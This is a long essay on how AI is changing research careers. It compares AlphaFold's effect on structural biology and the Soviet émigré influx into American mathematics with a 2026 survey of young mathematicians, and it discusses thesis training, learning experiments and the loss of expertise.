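AlphaFold could have drawn researchers towards proteins that nobody had studied, or towards those it predicted best. To study its effect across biology, Hill and Stein divided 546,646 proteins into two groups. About 8 per cent already had an experimental structure, so a prediction added little, while the rest gained new structural information. A trend that affected all protein research equally would not change the comparison between the groups. Before 2021, the number of papers grew at similar rates in both. Afterwards, papers on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to papers on the others, excluding papers that reported structures. Papers on the previously unsolved proteins also cited AlphaFold about 50 per cent more often, which supports the idea that AlphaFold caused the shift.

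The evidence on experimental structures is less clear. Sun and colleagues found that the share of novel proteins among them had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline stopped after AlphaFold's release, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the old trend. To check for other causes, they looked separately at papers that didn't cite AlphaFold and found no such change. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who study an unfamiliar protein have more reason to use a prediction and cite it.

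Mohnen and Gans compared about 530,000 proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold predicts with confidence. They allowed for different trends among proteins that already differed, for example in how much people knew about them. For a protein predicted confidently in full, they estimate that AlphaFold raised structure deposits by 41 per cent and follow-up deposits on already solved proteins by 64 per cent. The number of first structures did not increase, and the ones people solved were closer to known structures.

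The 41 per cent figure is consistent with Hill and Stein's steady total because it measures a difference between well-predicted and poorly predicted proteins. But Mohnen and Gans disagree with Sun and colleagues about whether AlphaFold encouraged experiments on novel proteins. The two teams define novelty differently and use different baselines, and the question remains open.

The answer also matters for future AI systems, which will learn from the experiments people choose to do now. Mathematicians face a similar risk if they all move to the areas where today's models help most.

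### Grants, theses and jobs

*AlphaFold and the future of structural biology* (2023), an editorial published in several crystallography journals, mentioned anecdotal reports that some reviewers of grants and papers thought AlphaFold had made experiments redundant. The editors disagreed, but they told authors who solved a new structure with the help of a prediction that their papers "must make new contributions to our biological understanding". A student who solves a structure this way therefore also has to learn something new about the biology to publish it in these journals.

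Other structural biologists felt a need to defend their work. Terwilliger's *The experiment is still very much needed (though AlphaFold helps a lot)* offers colleagues a paper to help them "make the case" for experiments. A Biophysical Society blog describes someone asking "are we still important?" after seeing AlphaFold predict a structure they had painstakingly solved.

These anecdotes show little about how many people lost or found jobs, and neither do the economists' studies, which mainly counted structures and papers. A survey of structural biologists gives some evidence about daily work. It comes from a version of Hill and Stein's paper quoted in *What Was AlphaFold?*, a polemical essay by the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project. The share of time the biologists spent on determining structures had fallen from 47 to 40 per cent. Only 6 per cent trusted predictions enough to skip experimental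 validation always or most of the time, while 29 per cent never did.

Hill and Stein also cite a study by Yu, who found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, and that this widened the citation gap between them and others. Lee Sedol noticed something similar among Go players.

The computational scientists who entered CASP may be a closer counterpart to mathematicians who prove theorems than experimenters are, because they had been trying to do exactly what AlphaFold did. One of them, Greener (2025), thinks structural biology is "in rude health" but is less sure about his own field. He recalls that his second thought on seeing the 2020 results was to wonder where they left his field. CASP struggled for funding until Google helped.

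According to Greener, much of the field now retrains, explains and extends AlphaFold, works on language models for protein sequences, or designs new proteins. He complains that his colleagues spent so long trying to obtain structures that they thought too little about what to do with them, and asks, "Shouldn't we have tried to use these to learn something?" Mathematicians who have many correct proofs they have not yet understood could ask the same question.

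### Why experiments were still needed

AlphaFold's high-confidence predictions can be wrong. Hill and Stein describe a comparison of about 100 predicted structures with experimental ones, in which about 10 per cent of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of position. AlphaFold 2 usually gives a single shape, although real proteins move and change shape when the acidity changes or another molecule attaches. A mutation can destabilize a protein without changing the prediction. Experimenters also sometimes find things they weren't looking for, such as a metal ion that the protein needs.

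Even a perfect protein structure is mostly useful for answering other questions. Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that Bouncer, a protein on the surface of zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilization, but didn't know how it recognized sperm. An AlphaFold prediction led the team to suspect that the sperm protein Tmem81 joins two others in a group that attaches to Bouncer. They tested this with experiments and published the result in *Cell* in 2024.

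Drug research has moved more slowly. Hill and Stein found no clear increase in early tests of possible drugs on the newly predicted proteins, though their estimates are imprecise. In Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026), Hill calls structure "only one piece of a very large puzzle". Researchers also have to learn what a protein does and whether it matters in a disease before testing drugs on it.

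Mathematicians can't count on the same need for checking. Once Lean has verified a proof and people have confirmed that the formal statement is the right one, no experiment could show the theorem to be slightly wrong. If mathematicians are to gain from machine proofs as structural biologists gained from AlphaFold's predictions, it has to be by using the results.

### Which parts of mathematics have onward uses?

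In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026), Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind uses "root node" to mean a bottleneck that AI should tackle first. Proving a widely believed conjecture may make less new work possible than its fame suggests, unless people can reuse the method. The Riemann hypothesis looks like a root node because so many theorems depend on it, but mathematicians have already spent a century working out what follows if it is true. Biologists couldn't work this way with a protein whose shape they didn't know, because they had no particular shape to assume. A surprising construction can be more immediately useful than such a proof, as the unit distance counterexample was for the sum-product problem.

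Some mathematical results are useful outside mathematics, even to people who don't understand the proofs. Cryptanalysis, the study of breaking codes, is the clearest case. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) mentions two results in academic cryptanalysis that Anthropic published in July. If such a result exposes a serious weakness in a code that people rely on, engineers have to replace the code and test the new one.

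New algorithms can also create work for other people, because a better exponent guarantees a saving only on sufficiently large problems. Programmers have to test whether a method is faster at the sizes they use, much as biologists have to test a prediction. Similarly, an engineer can't use a theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations to determine how well those equations describe a real fluid.

Most uses of new mathematical results are probably within mathematics, where people need lemmas, the smaller theorems used to prove bigger ones. A model that supplies lemmas on request is more like the AlphaFold database than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is, because researchers can take what they need and continue with their own projects. Such a model mainly helps people who, like Vasiliy Neckrasov, use proofs as parts of a larger project.

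Even these mathematicians are less secure than the experimenters were. After AlphaFold predicted the shape of Tmem81, Pauli's team had to work with real sperm and eggs, which AlphaFold couldn't do. In pure mathematics, the next step after a lemma is often another proof, which the model that supplied the lemma can also attempt.

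## American mathematicians after the Soviet influx of the 1990s

In the early 1990s, hundreds of mathematicians from the former Soviet Union joined the profession in the United States, while the number of university posts hardly changed. Economists have since followed the careers of nearly 30,000 Americans who were already publishing when the newcomers arrived. The influx has produced better data than any other sudden increase in the supply of theorem-proving ability.

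### Two separate communities

Soviet mathematicians had worked largely apart from the West since the 1930s. In 1936 a newspaper campaign accused Nikolai Luzin of Moscow State University of saving his best results for foreign journals. Stalin spared Luzin's life, but Soviet mathematicians took the campaign as a warning and afterwards published almost entirely in Russian. The authorities opened letters to and from abroad, and mathematicians needed special permission to publish there. After Victor Kac defected in 1977, he had to use Italian pseudonyms to publish joint work with his former adviser, who was still in the Soviet Union.

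The Soviet and American communities therefore grew strong in different subjects. A great teacher such as Andrey Kolmogorov could draw Moscow's best students into his own areas for decades. In the late 1980s, differential equations made up almost 18 per cent of Soviet papers but only about 5 per cent of American ones. In statistics, Soviet authors published 6 papers for every 100 by Americans.

Hardly anyone expected the Soviet Union to collapse, so Soviet and American mathematicians had not chosen their specialities with each other in mind. About 1,050 of some 12,200 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. These 336 increased the number of active mathematicians there by only about 1 per cent, but between 1992 and 2008 they averaged 27 papers each, compared with 7 for the Americans. They soon wrote about 12 per cent of the papers published in America in the ten fields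 most typical of Soviet mathematics.

Some American mathematicians were delighted by the influx. Persi Diaconis, then at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in the country who might know how to solve it. A Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, could help because his colleagues at home had done a lot of work on such problems. Young Americans looking for jobs had less reason to be pleased. People from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union filled 13 per cent of new faculty posts in 1991–92. Twelve per cent of new American mathematics PhDs were unemployed in 1991, although the country had also just been through a recession.

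### How to measure overlap

The economists Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, compared Americans who had worked on the same subjects as the Soviets with Americans who had not. They used a database that assigns every paper to one of 63 fields, and measured each person's overlap in three ways. One is an index of similarity:

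D = 1 − ½ Σ |aⱼ − sⱼ|

Here aⱼ is the share of the American's papers in field j before 1990, and sⱼ is the share of all Soviet papers in that field. Suppose there were only three fields, and Soviet authors wrote 50 per cent of their papers on differential equations, 30 per cent on probability and 20 per cent on statistics. An American with shares of 60, 40 and 0 per cent differs by 10, 10 and 20 percentage points. Half the total is 20 points, so the index is 0.8. An American with shares of 0, 10 and 90 per cent has an index of 0.3. The other two measures are the correlation between the two sets of shares and an index of the number of Soviet papers in the fields where the American worked.

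Borjas and Doran then modelled each person's output from 1978 to 2008:

papers in a year = personal level + effect of that year + effect of experience + θ × overlap (from 1992 onwards)

The personal level accounts for lasting differences in talent, and the year effect accounts for anything that affected all mathematicians equally. θ is the change after 1992 for mathematicians with high overlap relative to those with low overlap. It would be positive if the high-overlap group gained more from Soviet ideas than it lost to Soviet competitors, and negative if it lost more.

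### Fewer papers, more moves and more exits

The estimates of θ were negative. On the correlation measure, a mathematician with perfect overlap published 0.13 fewer papers a year after 1992, relative to one with no overlap. That adds up to 2.2 papers over 17 years, about a third of the average American's output. The papers such a mathematician published each year also received about 20 fewer citations.

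A loss of a third is an extreme case, because hardly anyone's work overlapped perfectly with Soviet interests, and the size of the loss depends heavily on how overlap is measured. Avner Friedman and Frank Harary were two of the most prolific American mathematicians, and Friedman's work was much closer to Soviet interests. Their scores imply that over 17 years someone like Friedman would lose about 1.5 more papers than someone like Harary on the correlation measure, 8 more on the similarity index, and less than half a paper more on the third measure, where the estimate could be due to chance. All three measures show a clear loss of citations.

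The quarter of American mathematicians most exposed to the influx also wrote nearly a fifth fewer papers that ranked in the top tenth by citations. Highly exposed mathematicians who wrote papers with an émigré avoided this decline, but didn't improve on their earlier record. Fewer than 3 per cent of American mathematicians had an émigré co-author. Émigrés may have picked the strongest partners, so it isn't certain that collaboration prevented the decline.

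Some mathematicians stopped publishing altogether. On the correlation measure, perfect overlap raised the chance of stopping at any given time by half. It tripled the chance for people in the first ten years of their careers and had no clear effect on more experienced people.

Others changed university, and perfect overlap with Soviet research fields raised the chance of a move by 17 percentage points. At universities that later hired an émigré, younger mathematicians were 10 points more likely to leave, but older ones were no more likely to leave than people elsewhere. Those who left these universities went, on average, to institutions that published 91 per cent fewer papers. This figure probably exaggerates the harm, because leading universities hired many of the émigrés and most moves from a leading university are to one that publishes less. Overlap had no clear link to the size of the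 drop.

The influx also affected students. Those with an émigré adviser went on to publish 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students, but only 3 per cent of students had one. Students whose American advisers worked in Soviet fields published less than before, and Borjas and Doran roughly calculate that the average student was slightly worse off.

### Total output barely changed

Borjas and Doran extended the pattern of each American mathematician's earlier career through 1992–1999 to estimate what each would have published without the influx.

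| Group | Forecast papers per year | Actual papers per year |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed quarter | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Least exposed quarter | 901 | 1,253 |
| All Americans | 9,482 | 8,875 |
| Soviet émigrés | – | 371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,246 |

Total output was slightly below the forecast. A second method, which covered the years to 2008, gave a total slightly above it, and neither difference was statistically significant. A later review, *How High-Skill Immigration Affects Science* (Borjas and Doran, 2014), calls the overall effect "mainly distributional", meaning that the émigrés' papers made up for those Americans no longer wrote.

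The émigrés' papers can't have replaced the Americans' one for one. The most exposed Americans published 1,047 fewer papers a year than forecast, a shortfall nearly three times the émigrés' output. Mathematicians who stayed in Russia could now also compete for space in Western journals, which may explain part of the gap. Errors in the forecast may explain another part, since the least exposed Americans published 39 per cent more than forecast.

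### Why good colleagues can lower output

In a second study, *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran (2015) set out a simple model of what happens when the number of mathematicians rises by m per cent. The newcomers bring ideas that help everyone, and φ measures how much. They also need posts, money and equipment, and α measures how much output depends on these resources. The output that one more mathematician adds changes by (φ − α)m per cent if the resources stay fixed, and by φm per cent if they grow as fast as the number of mathematicians.

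With φ = 0.1, α = 0.3 and 10 per cent more mathematicians, the first formula gives a fall of 2 per cent and the second a rise of 1 per cent. The ideas are equally good in both cases, but when resources are fixed, people lose more from competition than they gain from the ideas.

American resources stayed nearly fixed. Departments that award doctorates had 6,008 full-time faculty members with PhDs in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later, while the number at the 82 leading departments fell from 3,740 to 3,613. Arthur Jaffe, who chaired Harvard's mathematics department, and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in America, but all of them refused.

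Researchers' attention was also limited. A new result becomes part of the field only if leading researchers spend time on it, so when many strong papers arrive at once, some reasonably good ones that would previously have been read are overlooked.

Mathematicians who had lost their place in research rarely regained it. Borjas and Doran mention heavier teaching loads and jobs on Wall Street, both of which leave little time for research. The loss of citations was larger in 2000–2008 than in the 1990s.

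### Moving to other fields

*Cognitive Mobility* also tests the conclusion without relying on how much people published. If Soviet ideas had made differential equations and similar fields more rewarding to work on, Americans should have moved into them, but they moved out. Before the influx, Americans who had started in a typically Soviet field wrote 30 to 35 per cent of their later papers outside such fields. By 2005 the figure was about 50 per cent. Americans who had started elsewhere did not move into Soviet fields to a similar extent. Among beginners, the share of first papers in Soviet fields fell from 32 to 25 per cent.

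Before 1992, mathematicians leaving Soviet fields took an average of 2.3 years to produce their first paper in another kind of field, compared with 5.1 years afterwards. Moves in the opposite direction also became slower, but only from 2.2 to 3.4 years. After allowing for differences between individuals, Borjas and Doran still found about an extra year's delay for people leaving Soviet fields, perhaps because so many were trying to enter the same new areas at once.

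The most prolific mathematicians were the least likely to leave, and on one measure tenured mathematicians were also less likely to leave. They had less to fear from competition, and the best of them may have learned the most from the émigrés.

### Larger teams

Other economists, Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, used the same event to study how mathematicians work together. Their paper, *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (2013), leaves out papers with Soviet authors and measures the average number of authors on the rest. In fields where the Soviets had been strong, the average rose from 1.34 authors per paper in the 20 years before 1990 to 1.78 in the 20 years after. In other fields it rose from 1.26 to 1.55. With controls for other differences, teams in the Soviet fields grew by an extra 8 per cent.

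Agrawal and colleagues think teams grew because there was suddenly more to know. When nobody can master a whole subject, each person specializes and needs partners who know the rest. Authors in the Soviet fields did begin to work in fewer areas and cite more Soviet papers. Teams also grew in Japanese journals, although Japan received hardly any émigrés, so competition for jobs is an unlikely cause. The published version, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (2016), reaches the same conclusion.

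This account is more hopeful than Borjas and Doran's, but both can be true, since Americans could learn a great deal from Soviet work and still lose jobs and journal space to the people who knew it best. Larger teams make the fall in output more striking, because Borjas and Doran gave every author full credit for a joint paper.

### Objections to the method

The comparison needs a group unaffected by the influx, but none existed, because Americans who left the Soviet fields increased competition in the others. The comparison also shows only how one group fared relative to the other. The claim that total output didn't grow therefore rests on the career forecasts, which are the weakest part of the study.

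The end of the Cold War could have hurt the Soviet fields for reasons other than the influx, such as a loss of military interest. Borjas and Doran controlled for changes specific to each field in each year, and the relative loss remained.

A reviewer in the Los Angeles Review of Books (*Workers Are People*) accuses Borjas of committing the "lump of labor" fallacy in his wider writing on immigration by treating the amount of work in an economy as fixed. The criticism has less force here because the number of posts in mathematics barely changed. But universities had a choice about that number, and in Borjas and Doran's model the same influx would have made Americans more productive if posts had grown with it.

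Paper and citation counts are also a poor measure of a theorem's long-run value. Borjas and Doran acknowledge that a proof stays true forever, so a dull, unpublished result might have led to an important one later. Equally, the émigrés' theorems could turn out to be more valuable than their citations so far would indicate.

### Competitors that need no salary

Posts, journal space and experts' time are still scarce, so AI could displace mathematicians in a similar way. On one day in October 2026, OpenAI released about as many manuscripts as all the émigrés in America used to publish in two years. If the 1990s are a guide, mathematicians whose work is closest to what the models do well and those without a permanent post will lose most. The survey *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) also starts from the view that graduate students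 and postdocs have the most at stake.

But an AI model doesn't take a university post, so the comparison depends on whether competition in print can do harm by itself. Countries that received few émigrés offer some evidence. China received none, Japan seven and India eight, but mathematicians there could still face Soviet competition in international journals. Those whose research overlapped heavily with Soviet work suffered no measurable loss in China or Japan, but in India they lost almost as much as in the United States. Across the ten countries with the most mathematicians, Borjas and Doran found larger losses where more émigrés had arrived and where mathematicians published more in international journals. Competition in print can therefore probably do harm by itself, but ten countries is a small sample, and the pattern is much weaker across 26 countries. AI could also reduce the number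 of posts indirectly if universities decide to pay for fewer mathematicians.

American mathematicians in the 1990s could move to subjects with few Soviet experts, such as statistics or algebraic geometry. AI models prove theorems in most areas of mathematics, so someone who spends five years retraining may find the models just as strong in the new field. It may be safer to move to a different kind of work, such as explaining results or choosing which questions to study.

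AI models also keep improving, whereas the Soviet influx was a single event to which people could gradually adjust. Mark Braverman of Princeton writes that AI capability and adoption in mathematics are "still accelerating" (Braverman, 2026, *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*). The American mathematicians most exposed to the influx had not recovered some fifteen years later, and mathematicians may now face several such changes within one career.

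The most encouraging difference is that mathematicians can use AI themselves. Few American mathematicians wrote a paper with an émigré, but anyone with a subscription can work with AI. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) urge mathematicians to explore and interpret new mathematics with AI instead of competing with it to produce theorems. In the model, φ could be much larger than it was in the 1990s, and total output could grow as it didn't then. But higher output doesn't create posts, so a department with one vacancy would still hire one person even if every candidate used the same AI to publish twice as many papers.

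## Graduate students and postdocs in autumn 2026: training and careers

When Soviet mathematicians arrived in America in the 1990s, the competition most hurt people in the first ten years of their careers. In September 2026 three graduate students at MIT, Anna Brandenberger, Hanna Mularczyk and Dora Woodruff, began asking people at that stage how AI had affected their plans. They first asked people in their own department and sent the department an open letter about the answers. Then they wrote a longer questionnaire for graduate students and postdocs everywhere, which colleagues shared from 17 September to 8 October through departmental email lists, conference chat groups and word of mouth.

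*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* reports answers from 268 people at nearly 60 institutions, most of them in the United States. About 85 per cent were graduate students and 15 per cent postdocs, and most worked in pure mathematics.

### What the respondents expect

One question was whether the chance of continuing in academic mathematics had risen or fallen over the previous couple of months. For 69.9 per cent it had fallen, a figure the organizers found particularly striking. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, and Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) give further percentages from the survey's charts:

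| Subject | Gloomier answer | Brighter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 69.9% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a tenure-track job | 76.3% harder | 6.9% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% lower | 10% higher |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

The first row doesn't show how far anyone's chance of staying fell. A drop from 90 to 85 per cent counts the same as a drop from 90 to 10. According to Radar Digital, 81 per cent had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8 per cent had decided to do so and 56 per cent were undecided.

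The organizers call the survey an informal temperature check and say their own views may have influenced the questions and whom they contacted. The response rate is unknown, and people upset about AI had more reason to respond. The form also opened nine days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, when many mathematicians were alarmed. But nearly everyone answered before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, and everyone answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

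So 70 per cent is an unreliable estimate for young mathematicians in general. But 186 people said they had become less likely to stay, and the arrival of only 336 émigrés disrupted American mathematics in the 1990s.

Application and hiring figures will be better evidence than what people expect to do. The first figures since the summer's results will appear in 2027, because most American doctoral programmes take applications around December and make offers in the spring. In October, *Informal questionnaire for researchers* (Hagen 2026) invited mathematicians to answer questions publicly in their own words, though Hagen doesn't present it as a rigorous survey. Some of the questions are about each person's place in the profession and the economy, so the answers could show whether people with secure posts worry less.

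Senior mathematicians can offer little certainty. In *Letter to a worried student*, Madore (2026) makes no promises, but argues that computers can't understand mathematics for us and that solutions serve no purpose unless people understand them. This is a reason to learn mathematics, but not evidence that anyone will pay students to do it.

### Using AI without liking it

More respondents dislike AI than like it, but most use it. Among those who listed their uses, 85 per cent use it to search the literature, 68 per cent to look for mistakes and 54 per cent to prove particular results, while 13 per cent have had it write whole proofs. Of the 181 who answered a question about paying for subscriptions, 62 per cent paid at least part of the cost themselves. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that about 17 per cent of all respondents pay $200 a month for the most expensive ChatGPT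 plan.

One respondent would prefer never to use AI but fears falling behind, and would strictly follow a field-wide rule limiting its use. Without such a rule, anyone who abstains loses ground to those who use it, so a generation could come to rely on a tool that many of its members dislike.

Other respondents described gains. Some understand papers faster or no longer have to wait for an adviser to answer a question, and one finds AI at least as helpful as the adviser. Another gets stuck less often but has missed obvious observations that weren't among the model's suggestions: "If you're given 5 ideas, it's hard to keep looking for a 6th". One respondent hopes that AI will end the pressure to publish constantly. Another got a faulty proof of a simple lemma from AI and called the experiment a waste of time and money. A few thought it parochial to worry about mathematics when AI might endanger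 human survival.

### Scooped by a visitor

One respondent's team had agreed to use little AI on a problem, and none for ideas. They showed their unfinished work to a visiting graduate student, who gave the problem to a model without telling them and then privately sent the team's leader a proof. Another respondent had seen collaborators' papers "killed" by AI results, including OpenAI's non-sofic group.

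People are becoming more secretive as a result. Some no longer like to discuss their current work, and one says nobody can safely end a paper with a list of open questions any more. One respondent has already avoided at least two projects for fear that a model would solve the problem first. Another thinks students can no longer begin by publishing a partial result, as they often used to, because somebody may post the full solution first.

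A student who is scooped may have nothing else to show for two years of work. Being scooped therefore does more damage to a student than it did to Tristan Buckmaster, who already had a post and a reputation when OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof.

A model can also delay a project without solving the problem the project addresses. One respondent needed to understand an AI-generated paper closely related to their own work but couldn't make sense of even the main theorem. None of the paper's human authors could explain it clearly, and the respondent's project had been stuck for several weeks.

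### Why many don't want to digest proofs for a living

The survey also asked whether people would still want a career in mathematics if proof digestion became its main creative task. More than half said no, according to DeepTech.

This seems odd, because the respondents' favourite things about mathematics were understanding an area deeply and creating or enjoying beauty, with solving problems third. The explanation may be that, as one respondent sees it, people come to understand a proof by searching for it. This respondent compared reading an AI proof to crossing a bridge between two mountain peaks. Every plank is solid, but the walker has never touched the rock walls of the valley and doesn't know why the bridge had to be there.

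Others had practical objections. One suspected that tenured people were leading the conversation about digestion, and doubted that anyone would fund such work on a large scale. If models learn to explain proofs well, people who moved into digestion for job security could end up competing with machines again.

The result doesn't show how many people would accept digestion as half of their job, since the question presented it as the main creative task. *Navigating the AI Crisis* (Aougab, 2026), a guide for graduate students, points out that even people who have proved landmark theorems spend most of their working hours on other things, including interpreting and explaining mathematics.

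### What being stuck teaches

A small problem can show what a student gains from failed attempts. If someone chooses six different whole numbers from 1 to 10, must one of them divide another?

A student might start with examples and notice that no number in the list 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 divides another, so five numbers aren't enough and a proof has to use the sixth. The student might then pair neighbours, 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on up to 9 with 10. Any six numbers must include both members of one of these five pairs, but this doesn't answer the question, because the pair could be 9 and 10, and 9 doesn't divide 10.

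After this failure, the student knows to look for five groups in which the smaller of any two members divides the larger. Repeated doubling gives {1, 2, 4, 8}, {3, 6}, {5, 10}, {7} and {9}. Two of the six numbers must come from the same group, so one divides the other.

Anyone can check the final argument in a minute. The student who tried grouping neighbours first also knows why the groups have to be built by doubling, and has learned that changing the groups can sometimes rescue a counting argument. The failed attempt also proves a different theorem. Two of the six numbers must be neighbours, so they have no common factor above 1. Paul Erdős once gave this second problem to a gifted schoolboy, Lajos Pósa.

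According to *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research*, students who work through technical arguments develop a sense of when an approach is promising, when a problem is misleading them, and what would make an interesting new question. A thesis problem involves years of this work.

If a model can solve every problem within a beginner's reach, students can still learn from those problems, but whenever the work goes badly they have to resist looking up the answer. Other mathematicians also have less reason to involve beginners. One respondent's first paper began when an older graduate student needed someone to do a simple but tedious calculation. The older student then mentored the respondent for the rest of the PhD. Today the older student could give the calculation to a model, and the two might never work together.

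Some advisers are already less available. Respondents complained that some professors refer students who want human advice to AI, or send them AI-generated proofs to check. One student who had received several such proofs felt downgraded from "collaborator to machine checker".

### What a thesis no longer certifies

A committee can no longer tell from a theorem what its author knows, and *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Koberda, 2026) extends this point to the doctoral thesis. Readers usually can't tell how a student worked, so even a thesis written without AI is weaker evidence of what the student knows than it used to be, and the student loses some of the credit for it.

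One respondent observed that senior mathematicians proved their expertise before AI could do research. A postdoc with good papers from 2023 has the same kind of evidence, but someone who starts a doctorate now can never get it.

Koberda wants doctoral programmes to aim for "intellectual agency", the ability to choose worthwhile questions, recognize what one doesn't understand, and reject bad suggestions from people or machines. Koberda insists that this takes technical skill and is different from managing a team of models. A beginner can easily get a sophisticated argument out of a model but may need years of training to find the mistake in it.

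That last point is weaker now that Lean can find mistakes in proofs. But Lean can't check whether a definition is useful or a generalization is artificial, and people have mostly learned to judge such things by doing technical work themselves.

### Experiments on learning with AI

The best-known experiment on whether people still learn when a model helps them took place in a Turkish high school. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, randomly assigned classes, nearly a thousand pupils in all, to three kinds of mathematics practice. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took a test without help.

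One group practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. They did 48 per cent better in practice than pupils who had only their books and notes, but 17 per cent worse in the test, so a pupil who would otherwise have scored 60 would score about 50. They didn't realize that they had learned less. Another group used a version that gave hints prepared by teachers and avoided giving away answers. These pupils did 127 per cent better than the books-and-notes group in practice and about as well in the test.

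A later trial with adults comes closer to professional training. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent in a quiz afterwards, against 67 per cent for those without, and didn't finish the work significantly faster. People who asked the assistant for explanations did much better than those who let it write the code. However, participants chose how to use the assistant, so stronger learners may have been more likely to ask for explanations.

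AI can also teach well. Gregory Kestin and colleagues tested a specially designed AI tutor on 194 physics students at Harvard (*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, 2025). The students learned more than twice as much from it as from a well-taught class, and in less time.

All three experiments measured learning over a short period, using already organized material. The Turkish teachers could prepare hints because they knew the answers, but nobody can do this for an open problem. Doctoral students have also chosen their subject and mostly want to understand it, so they are probably less inclined than teenagers to copy answers.

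Keen students can still misjudge how much they are learning. One respondent who sometimes asks AI to digest papers finds it harder each time to work through one alone. The finding most relevant to doctoral work is that people can perform better with help while their unaided ability gets worse. A department that judges students only by papers written with AI could miss that decline.

### Proposals for doctoral training

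One respondent suggests giving PhD students small projects even if ChatGPT could do them. But a department that assigns such a project also has to accept the result as a thesis if a model solves the problem while the student is halfway through. Aougab advises students to keep reading standard texts and struggling with exercises, and criticizes advisers who tell them to abandon the old ways of learning. He compares their advice to giving up teaching integration when the program Mathematica appeared.

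Departments could also restrict AI in the early years. Koberda recommends combining independent and AI-assisted training, and distinguishes between handing over a task productively and doing so prematurely. A student who has proved many routine lemmas may lose little by giving the next one to a model, but a beginner who does the same could miss the chance to learn how to prove them.

Max Weinreich, quoted in *Math after AI* (2026), goes much further. He calls for policies against AI in student work, posts reserved for mathematicians who avoid it, and more tenure credit for papers written without it. The essay notes that it's unclear whether an "AI-free" paper could cite results that used AI. Such rules would also be hard to enforce, and one student who avoids AI already doubts that others are truthful about how much they use it. A limited ban during training seems more practical, because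 an adviser can watch a student work at a blackboard.

A third proposal is to test understanding in person. In *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, Glickenstein (2026) asks what programmes should assess now that students can use AI to avoid work, and proposes changes to courses, qualifying examinations, dissertations and defences. Etingof and Gerovitch want graduate education and hiring to depend more on talks, discussion, oral examinations, mentoring and joint work.

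Oral examinations work better for a department's own students than for job applicants. If three mathematicians examined each of 500 applicants for an hour, they would spend 1,500 hours in total, most of one person's working year. A shortlist of 15 would take only 45 hours, but the committee would have to choose those 15 mainly from papers and letters, the evidence that AI has weakened. Oral examinations also favour quick and confident speakers, and they are a better test of whether someone understands mathematics than of whether they can discover it.

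Aougab also recommends practising exposition, for example by organizing student seminars and writing up lecture notes. Students will have more reason to do so if committees reward it. According to DeepTech, the German mathematician Moritz Kaßmann wants evaluators to give more weight to explaining clearly, building a community and opening new directions. On 13 November the German Mathematical Society called on the whole community to create new conditions for young researchers, who face the most pressure from evaluation.

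Most departments have not yet adopted such changes. According to DeepTech, more than half of the respondents thought their department was doing too little, and most departments have no clear rules on how much AI a paper may involve or how to assess work done with it. One respondent described a department that was angry in private but had committed to nothing. In January 2026, MIT's leaders asked a committee to propose an AI policy for teaching. The committee concluded that the faculty first had to consider deeper questions about the meaning and value of an MIT education.

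Oral examinations may be the easiest of these changes to make. Many American doctoral programmes already have an oral qualifying examination, and nearly all end with a defence, although candidates rarely fail it. Departments could start by making these examinations harder.

### If nobody replaces the experts

Tim Gowers has proposed a thought experiment in which every mathematician dies but the whole mathematical literature survives. Would mathematics survive too?

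Newcomers could relearn a good deal from textbooks, which are written for beginners, but research papers would be much harder because they are written for readers who already know the field. Specialists also often know things that no one has written down, such as which part of a long argument is important, which tempting approaches fail and which published proofs contain mistakes.

The classification of finite simple groups shows how much can depend on such knowledge. The theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, and about a hundred mathematicians proved it in thousands of pages of journal articles. The project's leaders announced around 1980 that the proof was finished, but one large part remained incomplete until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004. Other specialists have spent decades rewriting the whole proof in a series of books, partly because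 the people who understand it are growing old.

AI changes Gowers's thought experiment because the models would survive along with the literature. They could fill in missing steps and answer questions, so newcomers might recover the subject much faster than from papers alone. Somebody would still have to want to learn it, and spend years doing so without a teacher who had been through the same process. Koberda imagines a future with an endless supply of formally verified theorems and almost no people who understand them.

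Mathematics could reach that state without a catastrophe if too few young people join the profession. Suppose a field has 80 experts with 40-year careers, and each year two retire and two newcomers replace them. If nobody new joins for ten years, the field still has 60 experts and may look healthy, especially if AI helps them write more papers. But its youngest member is now ten years into their career, and there are fewer people to teach the next generation.

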